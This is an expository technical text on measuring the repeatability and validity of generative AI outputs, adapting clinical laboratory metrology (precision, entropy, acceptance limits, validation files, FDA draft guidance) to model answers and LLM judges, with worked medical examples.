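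Evaluators can check whether a disagreement is stable by asking the same experts again after a few weeks, much as laboratories use duplicates to separate an analyser's scatter from real changes in a patient. Experts who change their minds were probably unsure or careless. If six of ten doctors pass a summary, four fail it, and all ten repeat their verdicts, the disagreement is stable. Reporting the split would then be more accurate than recording a pass, which would count a judge as wrong for agreeing with four of the ten doctors. No single verdict could match more than six.

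Some researchers, including the BanTMedQA team, keep only the answers on which raters agree. This gives cleaner labels, but a judge's results on such a set do not show how it handles contested answers.

In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) proposes a system for checking compliance with rules such as the EU's AI Act, in which a person reviews an answer if the judges' scores differ by more than a set amount. So far, Dussert has tested only four small models on 49 cases, where they agreed with the reference labels only 51.5 to 69.1 per cent of the time, and has not tested whether their disagreements identify the difficult cases. Judges this weak may disagree because some of them are wrong rather than because the case is difficult. Judges also often make the same mistakes, so an answer they agree on may still need checking.

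## Judging sameness when many answers are acceptable

Kappa and the ICC apply to verdicts and scores, which are easier to compare than whole answers. If a model writes ten treatment plans for one patient, the wording may differ in all ten, and several different plans may be acceptable. An evaluator has to decide which of the ten count as the same before measuring how repeatable the model is.

### Properties without a size

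A calcium concentration is a *quantity*, while a blood group is a *nominal property*, which means it has no size. Electropedia's entry *nominal property* gives other examples, such as the colour of a paint sample. Mari (2017), in *Toward a harmonized treatment of nominal properties in metrology*, explains the difference by the comparisons each allows. One calcium concentration can be equal to another, higher than it, or twice as high. Grades of pain such as mild, moderate and severe have an order, but we can't say severe pain is twice moderate pain. Two blood groups can only be the same or different.

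Blood groups A and O have no average, so they have no standard deviation either. JCGM's definition of measurement therefore excludes nominal properties such as blood group, and specialists speak of "examining" them instead. *Vocabulary on nominal property, examination, and related concepts for clinical laboratory sciences* (Nordin, Dybkaer and colleagues, 2018) adapts most of JCGM's terms to examinations. The conditions for repeatability hardly change. Trueness becomes the share of results that match a reference value, so if the reference is B and nine of ten results are B, the trueness is 0.9. Precision becomes a measure of how widely the results spread across the categories.

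The draft fourth edition of JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (ISO/IEC, 2026) has a new chapter on nominal properties, based mainly on work by Nordin and colleagues. The chapter includes terms for the uncertainty and traceability of examinations but none for their precision or repeatability, so the 2018 vocabulary is still the better guide to repeated answers. The JCGM working group that held a workshop on AI in November 2025 noted that uncertainty is relevant to AI classification and examination tasks.

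Written answers are harder to compare than blood groups. A laboratory knows before the test that the result will be A, B, AB or O, but nobody can list every possible treatment plan. A patient also has only one true blood group, but several treatment plans may be good. Software can turn each plan into a list of numbers and average the lists, but the average is not a plan a doctor could follow.

### Four tests applied to ten answers

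Suppose an evaluator sends a model the same request ten times. In it, a patient who takes the blood thinner apixaban lists their medicines and asks what to do about a sore knee. Either paracetamol or heat with gentle exercise is an acceptable answer in this case. Ibuprofen is not, because it raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take apixaban.

| Answers | Main advice | Further advice |
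|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Take paracetamol | Do not exceed the daily maximum |
| 5 and 6 | Take paracetamol | None |
| 7 and 8 | Use heat and gentle exercise | See a doctor if the knee is no better in two weeks |
| 9 | Use heat and gentle exercise | None |
| 10 | Take ibuprofen | Do not exceed the daily maximum |

Answers 1 and 2 are the same word for word, and the wording of all the others differs. Ten answers make 45 pairs. The share of pairs that match depends heavily on the test:

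| Test of sameness | Sizes of the groups | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 2, and eight single answers | 1 of 45 (2%) |
| Same set of claims | 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 | 8 of 45 (18%) |
| Similar meaning, judged by the main advice | 6, 3 and 1 | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Same outcome, judged by whether the advice adds a bleeding risk | 9 and 1 | 36 of 45 (80%) |

Checking whether two answers have identical text needs no judgement, and it suits a system that should return a fixed label or an exact quotation. It is too strict for advice, because answers that differ by one word count as different.

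To compare claims, the evaluator splits each answer into its separate claims, so two answers can match in part. A common measure is the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of claims found in both answers divided by the number found in at least one. Answers 1 and 5 share one claim out of two, so their similarity is 0.5. An evaluator who compared only the main advice would not notice that two of the paracetamol answers leave out the daily maximum, but comparing claims reveals the omission.

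The result of an outcome test depends on which outcome the evaluator picks. If the question were whether the patient takes a painkiller, the answers would split into groups of 7 and 3, with the ibuprofen answer in the same group as the paracetamol ones. The evaluator therefore needs to choose the outcome before seeing the answers, based on what could harm the patient.

### What entropy measures and what it misses

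Nordin and colleagues suggest *entropy* as a measure of precision for nominal properties. AI researchers apply the same formula to answers that they have grouped by meaning, and call the result *semantic entropy*. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) defines it as

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of the answers in each group. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, using natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 2.30 if all ten differed.

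The formula uses only the sizes of the groups. Five models that answer the question about the knee could compare as follows:

| Ten answers | Entropy | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 paracetamol, 5 heat and exercise | 0.69 | 0 |
| 6 paracetamol, 3 heat and exercise, 1 ibuprofen | 0.90 | 1 |
| 6 ibuprofen, 3 paracetamol, 1 heat and exercise | 0.90 | 6 |
| 9 paracetamol, 1 ibuprofen | 0.33 | 1 |
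| 10 ibuprofen | 0 | 10 |

The only model that never gives dangerous advice has twice the entropy of the one that gives it once in ten answers. The model that always recommends ibuprofen has an entropy of zero, as if it were perfect. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* describes this problem and suggests that token probabilities may reveal some consistent errors, because a model can repeat a wrong answer while giving its words a low probability. They would not reveal errors to which the model gives a high probability.

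Ten answers are also too few to find rare dangers. If a model recommends ibuprofen 10 per cent of the time, all ten answers will be safe in 35 per cent of tests. If it does so 1 per cent of the time, the evaluator needs about 300 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Small samples also tend to underestimate entropy because they miss rare meanings. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes research showing that two common ways of calculating semantic entropy give values that are too low, and it describes a proposed correction.

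Switching to another statistic does not solve the problem of unknown categories. Nordin and colleagues also mention an index of qualitative variation, which runs from 0 to 1. In their example, one system's ten results fall into groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and another's into groups of 6 and 4. The first system's results have higher entropy, but the second's score higher on the index. That ranking holds only if the index is scaled to the number of categories that appeared. If it were scaled to the four categories that were possible, it would agree with entropy. Evaluators of written answers can't choose between these scalings properly, because nobody knows how many meanings are possible.

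Entropy can also stay the same when a model's behaviour changes. If an update changed the model's answers from 6 paracetamol, 3 heat and 1 ibuprofen to 3 paracetamol, 6 heat and 1 ibuprofen, the entropy would still be 0.90. Nordin and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya distance to compare two sets of categorical results. It is zero when the proportions are identical and about 0.05 for this change. But it treats every category as equally important, so the evaluator should report the number of dangerous answers separately.

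### Grouping answers by meaning automatically

A person can sort ten answers by hand, but sorting hundreds of thousands requires software. One common method uses a model trained to judge whether one statement *entails* another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. The method groups two answers together only if each entails the other. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared the groupings from this method and another automatic one with a person's grouping of the same answers. On three measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89.

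Sorting answers into groups requires that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Mari points out that similarity does not work this way. Suppose A recommends paracetamol, B recommends paracetamol or heat, and C recommends heat. A reader might find A similar to B and B similar to C, but not A similar to C. If software compares each new answer with the first member of each group, the groups depend on the order of the answers. Starting with B gives one group of three, while starting with A puts C in a group of its own. Mari sees no better general solution than to assume that the problem does not arise. That assumption is reasonable for paint colours but riskier for long answers that partly overlap.

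Many evaluators skip the grouping and measure similarity directly, as in the bird flu study. Software called an encoder turns each answer into a list of numbers (an *embedding*), and the evaluator calculates the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested both approaches on pairs of short factual answers, with 1,000 pairs in each test. They changed only the key fact in correct answers, such as replacing Paris with Madrid as the capital of France. The two versions contradict each other, but their cosine similarity averaged 0.91. The entailment method made the opposite error, scoring answers with the same meaning as different. When two correct answers differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris"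 and a full sentence saying the same, their similarity averaged only 0.29. In the sore knee example, cosine similarity could easily group ibuprofen with paracetamol, and an entailment test could separate paracetamol answers because some are longer.

Hoche and colleagues trained their own encoder to process each answer together with its question and focus on the requested fact. It improved existing methods in 120 of 126 comparisons. But the training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This holds for questions about capital cities but not for treatment plans, where paracetamol and heat can both be right, so the results may not carry over to open-ended answers.

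A cosine has no fixed meaning in practice either. In *Examiner stratification reveals clinically relevant variability in large language model answers*, Alqahtani, Algarni and colleagues (2026) asked three models 50 patients' questions about root canal treatment, six times each, a day apart. GPT-4o's repeated answers had a median cosine of only 0.63, against 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.79 for Gemini 3 Flash. A review found that each model's repeated answers did not differ in their clinical recommendations or safety guidance. Yet contradictory answers scored 0.91 in another study. The two studies used different encoders and answers of different lengths, so an evaluator can't adopt a threshold from someone else's study.

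Alqahtani and colleagues also counted the edits needed to turn one answer into another. Gemini's answers varied the most in wording but were the most consistent in meaning. Length could explain part of the variation in wording, because Gemini wrote the longest answers and longer texts usually need more edits.

### Shyr and colleagues' four scores

The study by Shyr and colleagues is the most ambitious attempt to apply laboratory terms to free text. It used 912,000 answers to exam questions and rare-disease cases from ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-1B, a small model with about one billion parameters. Five prompts asked for different styles of reasoning, such as intuitive or Bayesian (updating probabilities as evidence comes in). The temperature was 0.5, and each token was sampled from the 30 most likely.

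Two of their scores describe the meaning of the answers, and two describe the probabilities of the tokens:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Semantic repeatability | (1 + average cosine between pairs of answers to one prompt) ÷ 2 |
| Semantic reproducibility | (1 + average cosine between the prompts' average embeddings) ÷ 2 |
| Internal repeatability | 1 − average token entropy ÷ log₂ 30 |
| Internal reproducibility | 1 − average difference in token entropy between prompts ÷ log₂ 30 |

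Token entropy uses the same formula as semantic entropy, but p is the probability of each candidate next token. Shyr and colleagues averaged it over every position in an answer and then over the 100 answers to the same prompt. Dividing by log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

ChatGPT-4's answers varied less in meaning under the Bayesian prompt than under the others. ChatGPT-4o-mini generally had the highest internal reproducibility on the exam questions. Shyr and colleagues suggest that scores varied less for the rare-disease cases because the models had not seen these cases in training and fell back on generic reasoning. They also mention the length and detail of the case descriptions. If the answers repeated many of those details, their embeddings would be similar whatever the diagnosis.

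#### Problems with the scores

Rescaling makes the semantic scores look better than the cosines behind them. A cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.9, and a cosine of 0, for two unrelated texts, becomes 0.5. After rescaling, the contradictory answers in Hoche and colleagues' test would score almost 0.96. Rescaling also halves every difference between two models' scores.

Semantic reproducibility also has the problem that distorted the bird flu study, where averaging each prompt's answers removed most of the variation between runs. Suppose a model gives one diagnosis in half of its answers to every prompt and a different one in the other half. The five average embeddings would be almost the same, so the score would be close to 1, even though two answers to different prompts would disagree about the diagnosis half the time.

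Shyr and colleagues describe internal repeatability as the stability of token probabilities across runs, but the score is based on average entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are within each run. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and 99 of them are certain. For the other, the model is equally likely to write "meningitis" or "encephalitis". That token has an entropy of 1 bit and the rest have none, so the average is 0.01 and the score is 0.998. The diagnosis would still differ between two runs half the time. If the model were instead equally likely to write either of two synonyms at every step, the score would fall to 0.80 although the meaning never changed. Internal reproducibility compares only the averages, so two prompts that lead to entirely different answers can get a perfect score if their average entropy is the same.

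Llama 3.2-1B had the highest semantic reproducibility on both sets of cases. Shyr and colleagues suggest that a small model may be less likely to overfit to the details of a prompt. It may also have followed the reasoning instructions less closely, or written generic text regardless of the prompt. Such output could be highly reproducible and still be wrong. The study did not measure how often Llama's diagnoses were right, so its results cannot show which explanation is correct.

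#### Consistency and correct diagnoses

Consistency did not correlate with diagnostic accuracy, but this finding covers only ChatGPT-4 on the exam questions. With four of the five prompts, repeatability scores did not differ significantly between the cases the model got right and those it got wrong. With the intuitive prompt, however, correct diagnoses had higher internal repeatability (p < 0.001). Reproducibility was not significantly associated with accuracy.

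This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Shyr and colleagues took the labels of right and wrong from an earlier study, in which physicians had checked a different set of ChatGPT-4's answers. The model may have diagnosed a case correctly in that study but incorrectly in many of the 100 new runs. Such labeling errors would hide a real relationship, and so would scores that barely change when the diagnosis changes.

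### Stable totals and changing checklists

A study of knee replacements shows what we can learn by comparing claims. At the two Chinese hospitals in the study, surgeons need to discuss possible costs with the patient before an operation. For example, a patient with diabetes may need extra glucose monitoring, and one who lives alone may need paid help after leaving hospital. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* tested whether ChatGPT-5.5 could read a patient's records and draft a checklist for the cost discussion.

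Before running the model, experts listed the items that each patient's checklist had to include. Two reviewers then decided whether the model's items conveyed the same core meaning as the experts' items, whatever the wording. For 24 of the 80 patients, the researchers had the model produce the checklist three times, each time in a new conversation. The experts had listed 180 necessary items in total for these 24 patients.

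| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary items covered | 149 (82.8%) | 151 (83.9%) | 150 (83.3%) |
| Patients whose checklist had a safety problem | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The totals are almost the same, but the runs covered different items. Only 126 of the 180 items, or 70 per cent, appeared in all three runs. Another 27 appeared in two runs, 18 in one and 9 in none. The Jaccard similarity between two runs was about 0.82. If the model had covered the same items every time, about 150 would have appeared in all three runs. If each item had independently had an 83 per cent chance of appearing in each run, about 104 would have. The actual figure of 126 lies between the two, so the model's omissions were partly systematic and partly random.

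In the study's other task, the model decided which of 17 relevant features, such as high blood pressure, each record contained. The totals were again stable over the three runs, but 24 of the 408 labels changed at least once.

The safety problems included telling the surgeon that extra costs were unlikely for a patient with a severe knee deformity. The safety classification changed between runs for three of the 24 patients. If the classification recorded only whether a checklist had a problem, the published figures imply that five patients had a checklist with a problem in at least one run, which is more than in any single run.

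A surgeon could combine the three drafts to cover 171 of the 180 items, or 95 per cent. But the combined draft would contain the safety problems from all three, so the surgeon would have more to check.

The researchers call this part of their work exploratory. They did not choose the 24 patients at random, and they used a public web interface that did not show the model's settings or exact version. The first run took place at least two days before the others, so the figures fall somewhere between repeatability and intermediate precision.

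### When variation is useful

A laboratory always wants two readings of the same tube to agree, but people who use a language model sometimes want its answers to differ. A novelist who asks for ten possible endings wants ten different ones, as does a chemist who asks for ten explanations of a failed experiment. If thousands of students ask the same model for an essay topic and it is highly repeatable, they will all write about the same thing.

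For such work, evaluators can count how many different acceptable answers a model gives in a fixed number of tries. Unlike a similarity score, this count distinguishes acceptable variety from error. Suppose one model offers the chemist the same plausible explanation ten times, and another offers seven different plausible explanations and three impossible ones. The first model is more repeatable and makes fewer errors, but the second may be more helpful to a chemist who can quickly rule out the impossible ones. A patient with a sore knee can't rule out bad answers this way, so the share of unacceptable answers should count for much more when evaluating medical advice.

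Variation between acceptable answers can also become harmful once someone has acted on one of them. Either of two antibiotics may suit a patient at the start of treatment, but if the model recommends one on Monday and the other on Wednesday, the doctor may wonder whether to switch halfway through the course. An evaluator should therefore test follow-up questions with the earlier advice included in the prompt. The right answer is usually to continue with the first antibiotic.

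### Agents and long conversations

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a calendar. Each step depends on the ones before it, so small differences accumulate. If two runs have a 98 per cent chance of making the same choice at each step, they have only a 67 per cent chance of making the same choices across all 20 steps of a task. However, different steps can lead to the same result, so an outcome test usually suits agents better than comparing their steps. The test should also cover side effects, so that an agent fails if it books the right appointment but deletes three others.

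Differences between runs also build up over a long conversation. Suppose the patient with the sore knee does not mention apixaban at first. The model asks about other medicines in some runs but not in others, and the rest of the conversation depends on whether it asks. Evaluators can't send the same user replies in every run, because some would not make sense after what the model wrote. They can have another model play the patient, but that model's replies also vary, and this variation becomes part of the result.

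Agents can also change the conditions for the next run. If an agent books the last free appointment on Friday, the next run of the same request starts with Friday fully booked. Factories have a similar problem with *destructive testing*. To find the strength of a weld, an engineer pulls it until it breaks, so the test can't be repeated on that weld. Engineers instead test several nearly identical welds from one batch, which mixes differences between the welds with measurement error. Nordin and colleagues' laboratory repeatability conditions allow this, since they permit repeats on "the same or similar objects".

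Unlike the engineer, evaluators of agents can often start every run from the same state by saving a copy of the calendar before the first run and restoring it before each repeat. This does not work for live websites, real customers or emails that the agent has already sent. In those cases the evaluator has to use similar tasks, and as with the welds, differences in difficulty between the tasks will look like variation in the agent.

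#### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise an agent's repeated attempts in two ways that can give opposite impressions. If an agent has an 80 per cent chance of success at each try, its chance of succeeding at least once in four tries (often written pass@4) is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8 per cent. Its chance of succeeding all four times (often written pass^4) is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent.

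The chance of at least one success in several attempts is the relevant figure when someone can easily recognise a good result and discard the rest, as a programmer can by running automatic tests. For a clinic whose agent books appointments for four patients, the chance of success every time matters more, because each patient gets only one attempt.

The calculation assumes that every task has the same 80 per cent chance and that the tries are independent. Three agents with the same average can differ greatly:

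| Agent | Average success | At least once in four | All four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| Certain on half the tasks, 60% chance on the rest | 80% | 98.7% | 56% |
| Certain on 80% of tasks, never succeeds on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An evaluator therefore has to repeat each task and calculate the figures for each one separately. Raising the overall average to the fourth power would give 41 per cent for all three agents, even though the last agent is completely repeatable. That agent's users would benefit from knowing which tasks it always fails.

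### Scoring defined properties

Someone who wants to keep the laboratory's methods can reply that evaluators can score particular properties of each answer and analyse those scores, instead of comparing whole answers. Metrologists sometimes do the same with colour. The colour of a paint sample is a nominal property, but according to Electropedia, a pure colour also has a wavelength, which is a measurable quantity.

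An evaluator could score each answer to the sore knee question on whether its advice is safe with apixaban, whether it gives a daily maximum for any drug it recommends, and whether it explains when to see a doctor. The ten answers would score 9 out of 10 on safety, 5 out of 7 on the daily maximum and 2 out of 10 on seeing a doctor. Paracetamol and heat both pass the safety test, so acceptable variation no longer counts as error. An answer that recommends ibuprofen fails, even if its wording is similar to that of a safe answer. Nordin and colleagues treat yes-or-no values that can be ordered as ordinal quantities, so the scored answers are no longer nominal. With many questions, the evaluator can calculate a total for each run and use the nested designs, variance components and repeatability limits that laboratories use for glucose.

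This is a strong reply, and the method is probably the best available for most medical and commercial uses. The knee-replacement study shows that it can work, since its two reviewers, who had trained on example items, agreed on 97.3 per cent of their decisions about whether the model's items matched the experts' list, with a kappa of 0.94.

Alqahtani and colleagues had much less success with broader properties. Four dental examiners, who had written criteria but no practice session, scored answers for qualities such as accuracy, awareness of risk and usefulness of the next steps. The ICC for their combined scores, calculated separately for each model, was close to zero for all three. Answers of similar quality may have lowered it, but scores with such a low ICC cannot be used to tell which of a model's answers are better. All four examiners still gave GPT-4o the lowest scores overall. Properties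 therefore need definitions narrow enough for raters to apply consistently, and any repeatability figure will include the raters' remaining errors.

A list that experts write in advance also can't include problems nobody expected. In the knee-replacement study, the model wrote 716 items across all 80 patients. A score based only on the experts' list would have ignored 12 of these that were safety problems and given no credit for 132 that were useful additions. The researchers caught them because they also classified every item that was not on the list. Other evaluators can ask raters to flag anything harmful, although raters are likely to agree less on such an open question.

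Scores for separate properties also leave out how the parts of an answer fit together. A discharge summary can contain every required fact but leave the urgent one until the last paragraph. A model can write essays that argue for a policy in one run and against it in the next, yet get the same high marks for clarity, organisation and accuracy about sources every time, so that the standard deviation of each score is zero. A reader who wanted a well-written essay could call this perfect repeatability, but one who wanted the model's advice on the policy would find none.

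## Setting acceptance limits and assembling the validation evidence

Someone has to decide what score is good enough for each property. Laboratories do this before they test an assay, by working out how much error patients can tolerate and setting acceptance limits, the thresholds that the performance figures must meet. They then collect the results in a validation file, which covers much more than precision.

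### The validation file, element by element

The table compares the usual contents of an assay's validation file with the nearest tests for a generative model. A close match means the laboratory method works with few changes. A partial match means it works only for some outputs or covers only some of the questions. An empty match means the laboratory's concern barely applies to generative models.

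| Element | The laboratory's question | Nearest test for a model | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | How much do repeated results differ? | Repeated runs over several sessions and days | Close for scores, partial for free text |
| Trueness | How far is the average from a reference value? | Comparison with answers that experts agreed beforehand | Partial |
| Detection limit | What is the smallest amount that the assay can tell from none? | Findings hidden in notes, from obvious to subtle | Partial |
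| Measuring range | Between which values are results reliable? | Requests of varying length, difficulty and language | Partial |
| Interference | Do other substances change the result? | Irrelevant text added to a request | Close |
| Specimen stability | How long can a specimen wait before its result changes? | None for the text itself | Empty |
| Commutability | Does test material behave like patients' specimens? | Benchmark items compared with new, real requests | Close |

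Trueness applies only partly to generative AI because assessing it requires a reference. A laboratory can compare its glucose results with those of a better method, but the best available reference for a treatment plan is often a panel of experts, who may disagree.

To find a detection limit, laboratories first measure blanks, samples that contain none of the substance, because even these can give small readings. For a model that searches patients' notes for a latex allergy, the blanks are notes that don't mention one. Suppose the model wrongly reports an allergy in 3 per cent of them. If 20 of 1,000 patients have the allergy and the model finds them all, it will also report about 29 allergies that don't exist. The evaluator can't then look for the smallest detectable amount, as a laboratory would, because findings in text have no concentration. A clearly worded allergy on page 40 may be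 easier to find than an ambiguous one on page 1. The evaluator can instead report a separate detection rate for each kind of mention.

When a specimen's concentration is above the measuring range, laboratory staff dilute it, measure it again and multiply the result by the dilution factor. A hospital can similarly split a record that is too long for a model, but a summary assembled from the parts may miss the link between a drug on the first page and a side effect on the last. The comparison with laboratories is closer for numerical estimates, because an evaluator can plot them against true values, as laboratories do, to find where they are inaccurate.

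Interference tests transfer well to generative AI. A laboratory splits a specimen in two, adds a suspect substance to one half (such as haemoglobin, which leaks from burst red blood cells) and compares the results. An evaluator can do this even more exactly with text, for example by adding a colleague's mistaken guess at the diagnosis to one copy of the notes. The evaluator should run the model several times on each copy, or ordinary variation will look like interference. Experts should also confirm that the added text doesn't change the right answer. The weak point is coverage, because nobody has a list of common sources of interference for text like the one laboratories have for specimens.

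Specimen stability has no real counterpart in AI evaluation because stored text doesn't decay, but reference answers can go out of date. A new treatment guideline may make an answer wrong, so each one needs a review date.

#### Leaked items and commutability

Laboratories often test their analysers with processed material, such as freeze-dried serum, because it keeps longer than fresh specimens. Processing can make the material *non-commutable*, meaning that two analysers that agree on patients' specimens disagree on it. *User Verification of Precision and Estimation of Bias* (Carey, Durham and colleagues, 2014) lists a separate CLSI guideline for detecting this. The laboratory measures processed and unprocessed samples by two procedures and checks whether the processed ones behave differently.

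Benchmark items can fail in the same way. If a model's training data included the items, the model may have memorised their answers. Suppose an evaluator gives two models 400 new questions from a hospital and 400 benchmark items:

| | New hospital questions | Benchmark items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 95% | +15 points |
| Model B | 78% | 79% | +1 point |

If the benchmark were just easier than real questions, both models should gain by about the same amount. Model A gains 14 points more than model B, nearly four standard errors, so the benchmark items don't behave like real questions for model A. The items may have leaked, or model A may have been trained on similar questions. Either way, the benchmark inflates model A's lead from two points to 16. Because items can leak at any time, evaluators need to repeat the comparison for each new model.

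### From clinical need to an acceptance limit

Carey and colleagues note that performance requirements can come from regulations, from medical usefulness or from both. A common way to express them is *total allowable error*, the largest error in a single result that would still be acceptable. The laboratory compares it with the assay's estimated total error:

total error = size of the bias + 1.65 × standard deviation.

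The glucose assay in CLSI's example had an average of about 244 mg/dL and a within-laboratory standard deviation of 3.6 mg/dL. Suppose doctors say that an error above 20 mg/dL at this level could lead them to choose the wrong insulin dose, and a comparison with a reference method shows a bias of +5 mg/dL. The total error is 5 + 1.65 × 3.6, or 10.9 mg/dL, so the assay passes. With a bias of +15 mg/dL and the same precision, the total error would be 20.9 mg/dL, so the assay would fail and the laboratory would need to recalibrate it.

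The multiplier is 1.65 because 5 per cent of normally distributed values lie more than 1.65 standard deviations above the average. A positive bias pushes nearly all the large errors to one side, so about 95 per cent of results stay within the calculated total. Without bias, 5 per cent would fall outside on each side, so the formula is slightly too lenient.

This calculation can be badly wrong for a model because it treats the bias as roughly the same for every specimen. In the burn study, Fable 5's average bias was 2.2 percentage points, and its five answers to a typical photograph had a standard deviation of about 2. The formula would give a total error below 6 points, yet the average error of a single answer was 7.9, because overestimates on some photographs and underestimates on others partly cancelled out in the average bias. Carey and colleagues similarly warn that an assay with acceptable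 precision and bias can still have an unacceptable total error when other effects matter. They cite a CLSI guideline for estimating total error directly. An evaluator can do this for a model by comparing single answers with reference answers across many items and finding the limit that 95 per cent of the errors stay within.

Advice in free text has no units, so its limit has to be a rate of unacceptable answers, which can also be based on clinical need. Suppose a hospital uses a model to produce 10,000 discharge summaries a year, and the doctors who check them catch nine in ten dangerous errors. If the hospital will accept at most one uncaught dangerous error a year, the model can make at most ten, or one in every 1,000 summaries. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below this limit, the hospital would have to check about 3,000 summaries and find no dangerous errors. Less serious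 faults, such as leaving out a useful detail, can have a looser limit, which requires a smaller test.

### Piloting a threshold before fixing it

A limit can make clinical sense and still be useless if the test is too small. Suppose a judge has to give the same verdict twice on at least 99 of 100 answers, a requirement similar to the one that Zhu and Zhang's judge failed. If p is the true rate of matching verdicts, the chance of passing is the chance of at most one mismatch:

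p¹⁰⁰ + 100 × (1 − p) × p⁹⁹.

The table compares this test with one that has the same 99 per cent threshold but six times as many answers:

| True rate of matching verdicts | Chance of at least 99 matches in 100 | Chance of at least 594 matches in 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | Almost zero |
| 98% | 40% | 4% |
| 99% | 74% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 91% | 97% |

The small test has a 40 per cent chance of passing a judge with twice the permitted mismatch rate, and a 9 per cent chance of failing one that comfortably meets the requirement. The larger test distinguishes these two judges well. For a judge exactly at the threshold, the result depends largely on chance at either size, so the evaluator has to decide which judges the test must tell apart.

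The formula also assumes that mismatches are independent, but they may cluster when a server is busy. Suppose one session in five is busy and has 8 per cent mismatches, while the others have 0.5 per cent. The overall match rate is still 98 per cent. But if all 100 verdicts come from one session, the judge passes 73 per cent of the time rather than 40 per cent, because most sessions are quiet.

A simulation can take such clusters into account. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

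1. Use the clinical need to choose one rate that is clearly unacceptable and another that is comfortably good.
2. Run a small pilot over several sessions to see how much the results vary and whether mismatches cluster.
3. Simulate the full test thousands of times for both rates, keeping the clusters seen in the pilot, and add sessions or items until the bad system rarely passes and the good one usually does.
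4. Write down the threshold, the analysis and the rules for failed requests, then run the test on new items.

The pilot should determine the size of the test but not the limit. If an evaluator lowers the limit until the pilot model passes, the limit no longer reflects what patients need. Sometimes the simulation shows that no affordable test can separate good systems from bad ones. The evaluator then has to find a better measure or abandon the test.

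### A five-day check by the buyer

EP15, a CLSI guideline by Carey and colleagues, describes a shorter study for checking a manufacturer's precision claim. Staff measure a sample five times a day for five days, and the 25 readings are used to estimate repeatability, within-laboratory precision and bias. The method is simple enough for a small laboratory in a doctor's office.

Carey and colleagues warn that the study has "relatively weak power" to reject a false claim. Five readings a day give four degrees of freedom for each day, or 20 in all. If an assay exactly meets its claim, the estimated repeatability will be more than 25 per cent above the claimed standard deviation only one time in twenty, so a laboratory can reasonably accept any estimate up to that point. The chance of passing then depends on the true standard deviation:

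| True standard deviation | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Equal to the claim | 95% |
| 25% above the claim | 55% |
| 50% above the claim | 17% |
| Twice the claim | Less than 1% |

A hospital that buys a model could choose 200 of its own questions, with reference answers, and run them five times a day for five days, or 5,000 requests in total. Suppose the developer reports an average score of 70 per cent on a 500-item benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. A benchmark score varies more between runs when there are fewer items, whereas an assay's precision doesn't depend on how many patients the laboratory tests. The hospital therefore has to scale the developer's standard deviation to 1.0 × √(500 ÷ 200), or about 1.6 points, and would accept an estimate of up to 2.0 points from its own runs. This scaling assumes that the model's answers vary about as much between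 runs on the hospital's questions as on the developer's.

Suppose the scores within a day have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which passes, and the five daily averages have a standard deviation of 1.0. The variance between days is then 1.0² − 1.8² ÷ 5, or about 0.35. Adding this to 1.8² and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 1.9 points over the whole study, so the day made little difference.

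The average score is harder to interpret. If the hospital gets 64 per cent, six points below the developer's figure, the gap could be due to chance. Chance differences in difficulty give the hospital's average a standard error of about 2.8 points and the developer's about 1.8, so a gap of up to about 6.6 points could arise from the choice of questions alone. Only testing with more questions could show whether the difference is real. A clear difference would show that the hospital can't rely on the developer's figure, but it would not prove the figure wrong, since the hospital's questions may be harder.

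If the developer publishes no spread, the hospital can set its own requirement. It should then plan a longer study, because 25 runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

### What the US Food and Drug Administration has said

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some generative AI products as medical devices. Its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) covers AI devices in general. An appendix on performance validation defines repeatability and reproducibility much as JCGM does, except that for reproducibility the company has to specify the changed conditions beforehand. FDA issued the draft for comment only, so a company should look for a final version before relying on its wording. Even final guidance of this kind generally contains recommendations rather than legal requirements.

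FDA does not expect a precision study for every device, for example because repeated use may harm patients, as with radiation, or because the patient's condition may change between measurements. A company may need a precision study if its device estimates something that an accepted reference method can also measure, such as the size of a burn. If the device is more like a questionnaire and measures something less well defined, FDA suggests additional evidence that it measures what it is supposed to. The draft's main precision statistics are the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation, calculated from a continuous output such as a probability.

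The draft is stricter about acceptance limits. A company should set them before the study and compare them with a confidence limit, because a single best estimate ignores chance error. Even 100 matching verdicts out of 100 would not show that a judge's true match rate is above 99 per cent, because the 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to 96.4 per cent. Showing a rate above 99 per cent would take 368 matches in a row.

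Companies should also account for repeated results from the same patient, because these results are not independent. If a model gives ten answers about each of 100 patients, and the correlation between answers about the same patient is 0.5, the 1,000 answers contain only about as much information as 182 independent ones.

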